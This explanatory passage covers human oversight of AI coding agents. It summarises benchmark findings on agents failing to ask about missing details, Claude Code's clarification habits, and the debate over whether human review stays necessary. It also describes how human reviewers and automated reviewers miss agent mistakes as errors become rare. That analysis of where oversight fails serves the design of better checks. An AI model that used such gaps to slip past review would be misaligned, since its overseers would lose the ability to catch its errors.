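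Agents are also poor at noticing that they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details from each of 300 coding and database tasks. One task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. With full information, four frontier models solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to discover the gaps and ask about them, they solved 4% to 24%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing or obscured details, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14%.

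The test is strict because missing one gap usually means failing the task. Newer models may do better. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which raised its success rate, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task. The agent doesn't always need an expert to answer its questions, since the kettle shop's customer can often supply the missing detail.

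In ordinary use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Each question also takes up a person's attention, which other agents may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. It finds that an agent with no other work left should choose between searching again and asking based on how many searches have already failed.

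### Lasting principle or temporary patch?

Some researchers expect human review to remain necessary however good models become. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people changed their minds during a task and disagreed about what counted as a good enough answer. A better model can't look up a preference that the user hasn't formed yet. Others see review as a stopgap that can't keep up with the volume of work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep pace with generated code. Anthropic argues more narrowly that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

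The evidence suggests that human input makes an agent more reliable when the question is what somebody wants, but adds little as routine approval. In Anthropic's experiment, people rejected few dangerous commands, and an automated reviewer caught far more. But Anthropic's automated reviewer failed mostly by misjudging what the user had agreed to, and the models in the tests by Trinh and colleagues solved almost none of the incomplete tasks when they couldn't ask questions.

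People may check an agent's work less carefully when its mistakes become rare, so better agents won't necessarily make human review easier. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained just six people, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds more widely, a higher $m$ will cancel some of the gain from a lower $e$. For example, if an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% while the share of mistakes reviewers miss rises from 30% to 90%, the rate of uncaught mistakes falls only from 0.6% to 0.45%.

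The kettle shop can measure its own $m$ by occasionally adding a test refund with a known mistake to the approval queue, set up so that approving it pays nobody. If staff approve most of these test refunds, the approval step adds delay and very little protection.
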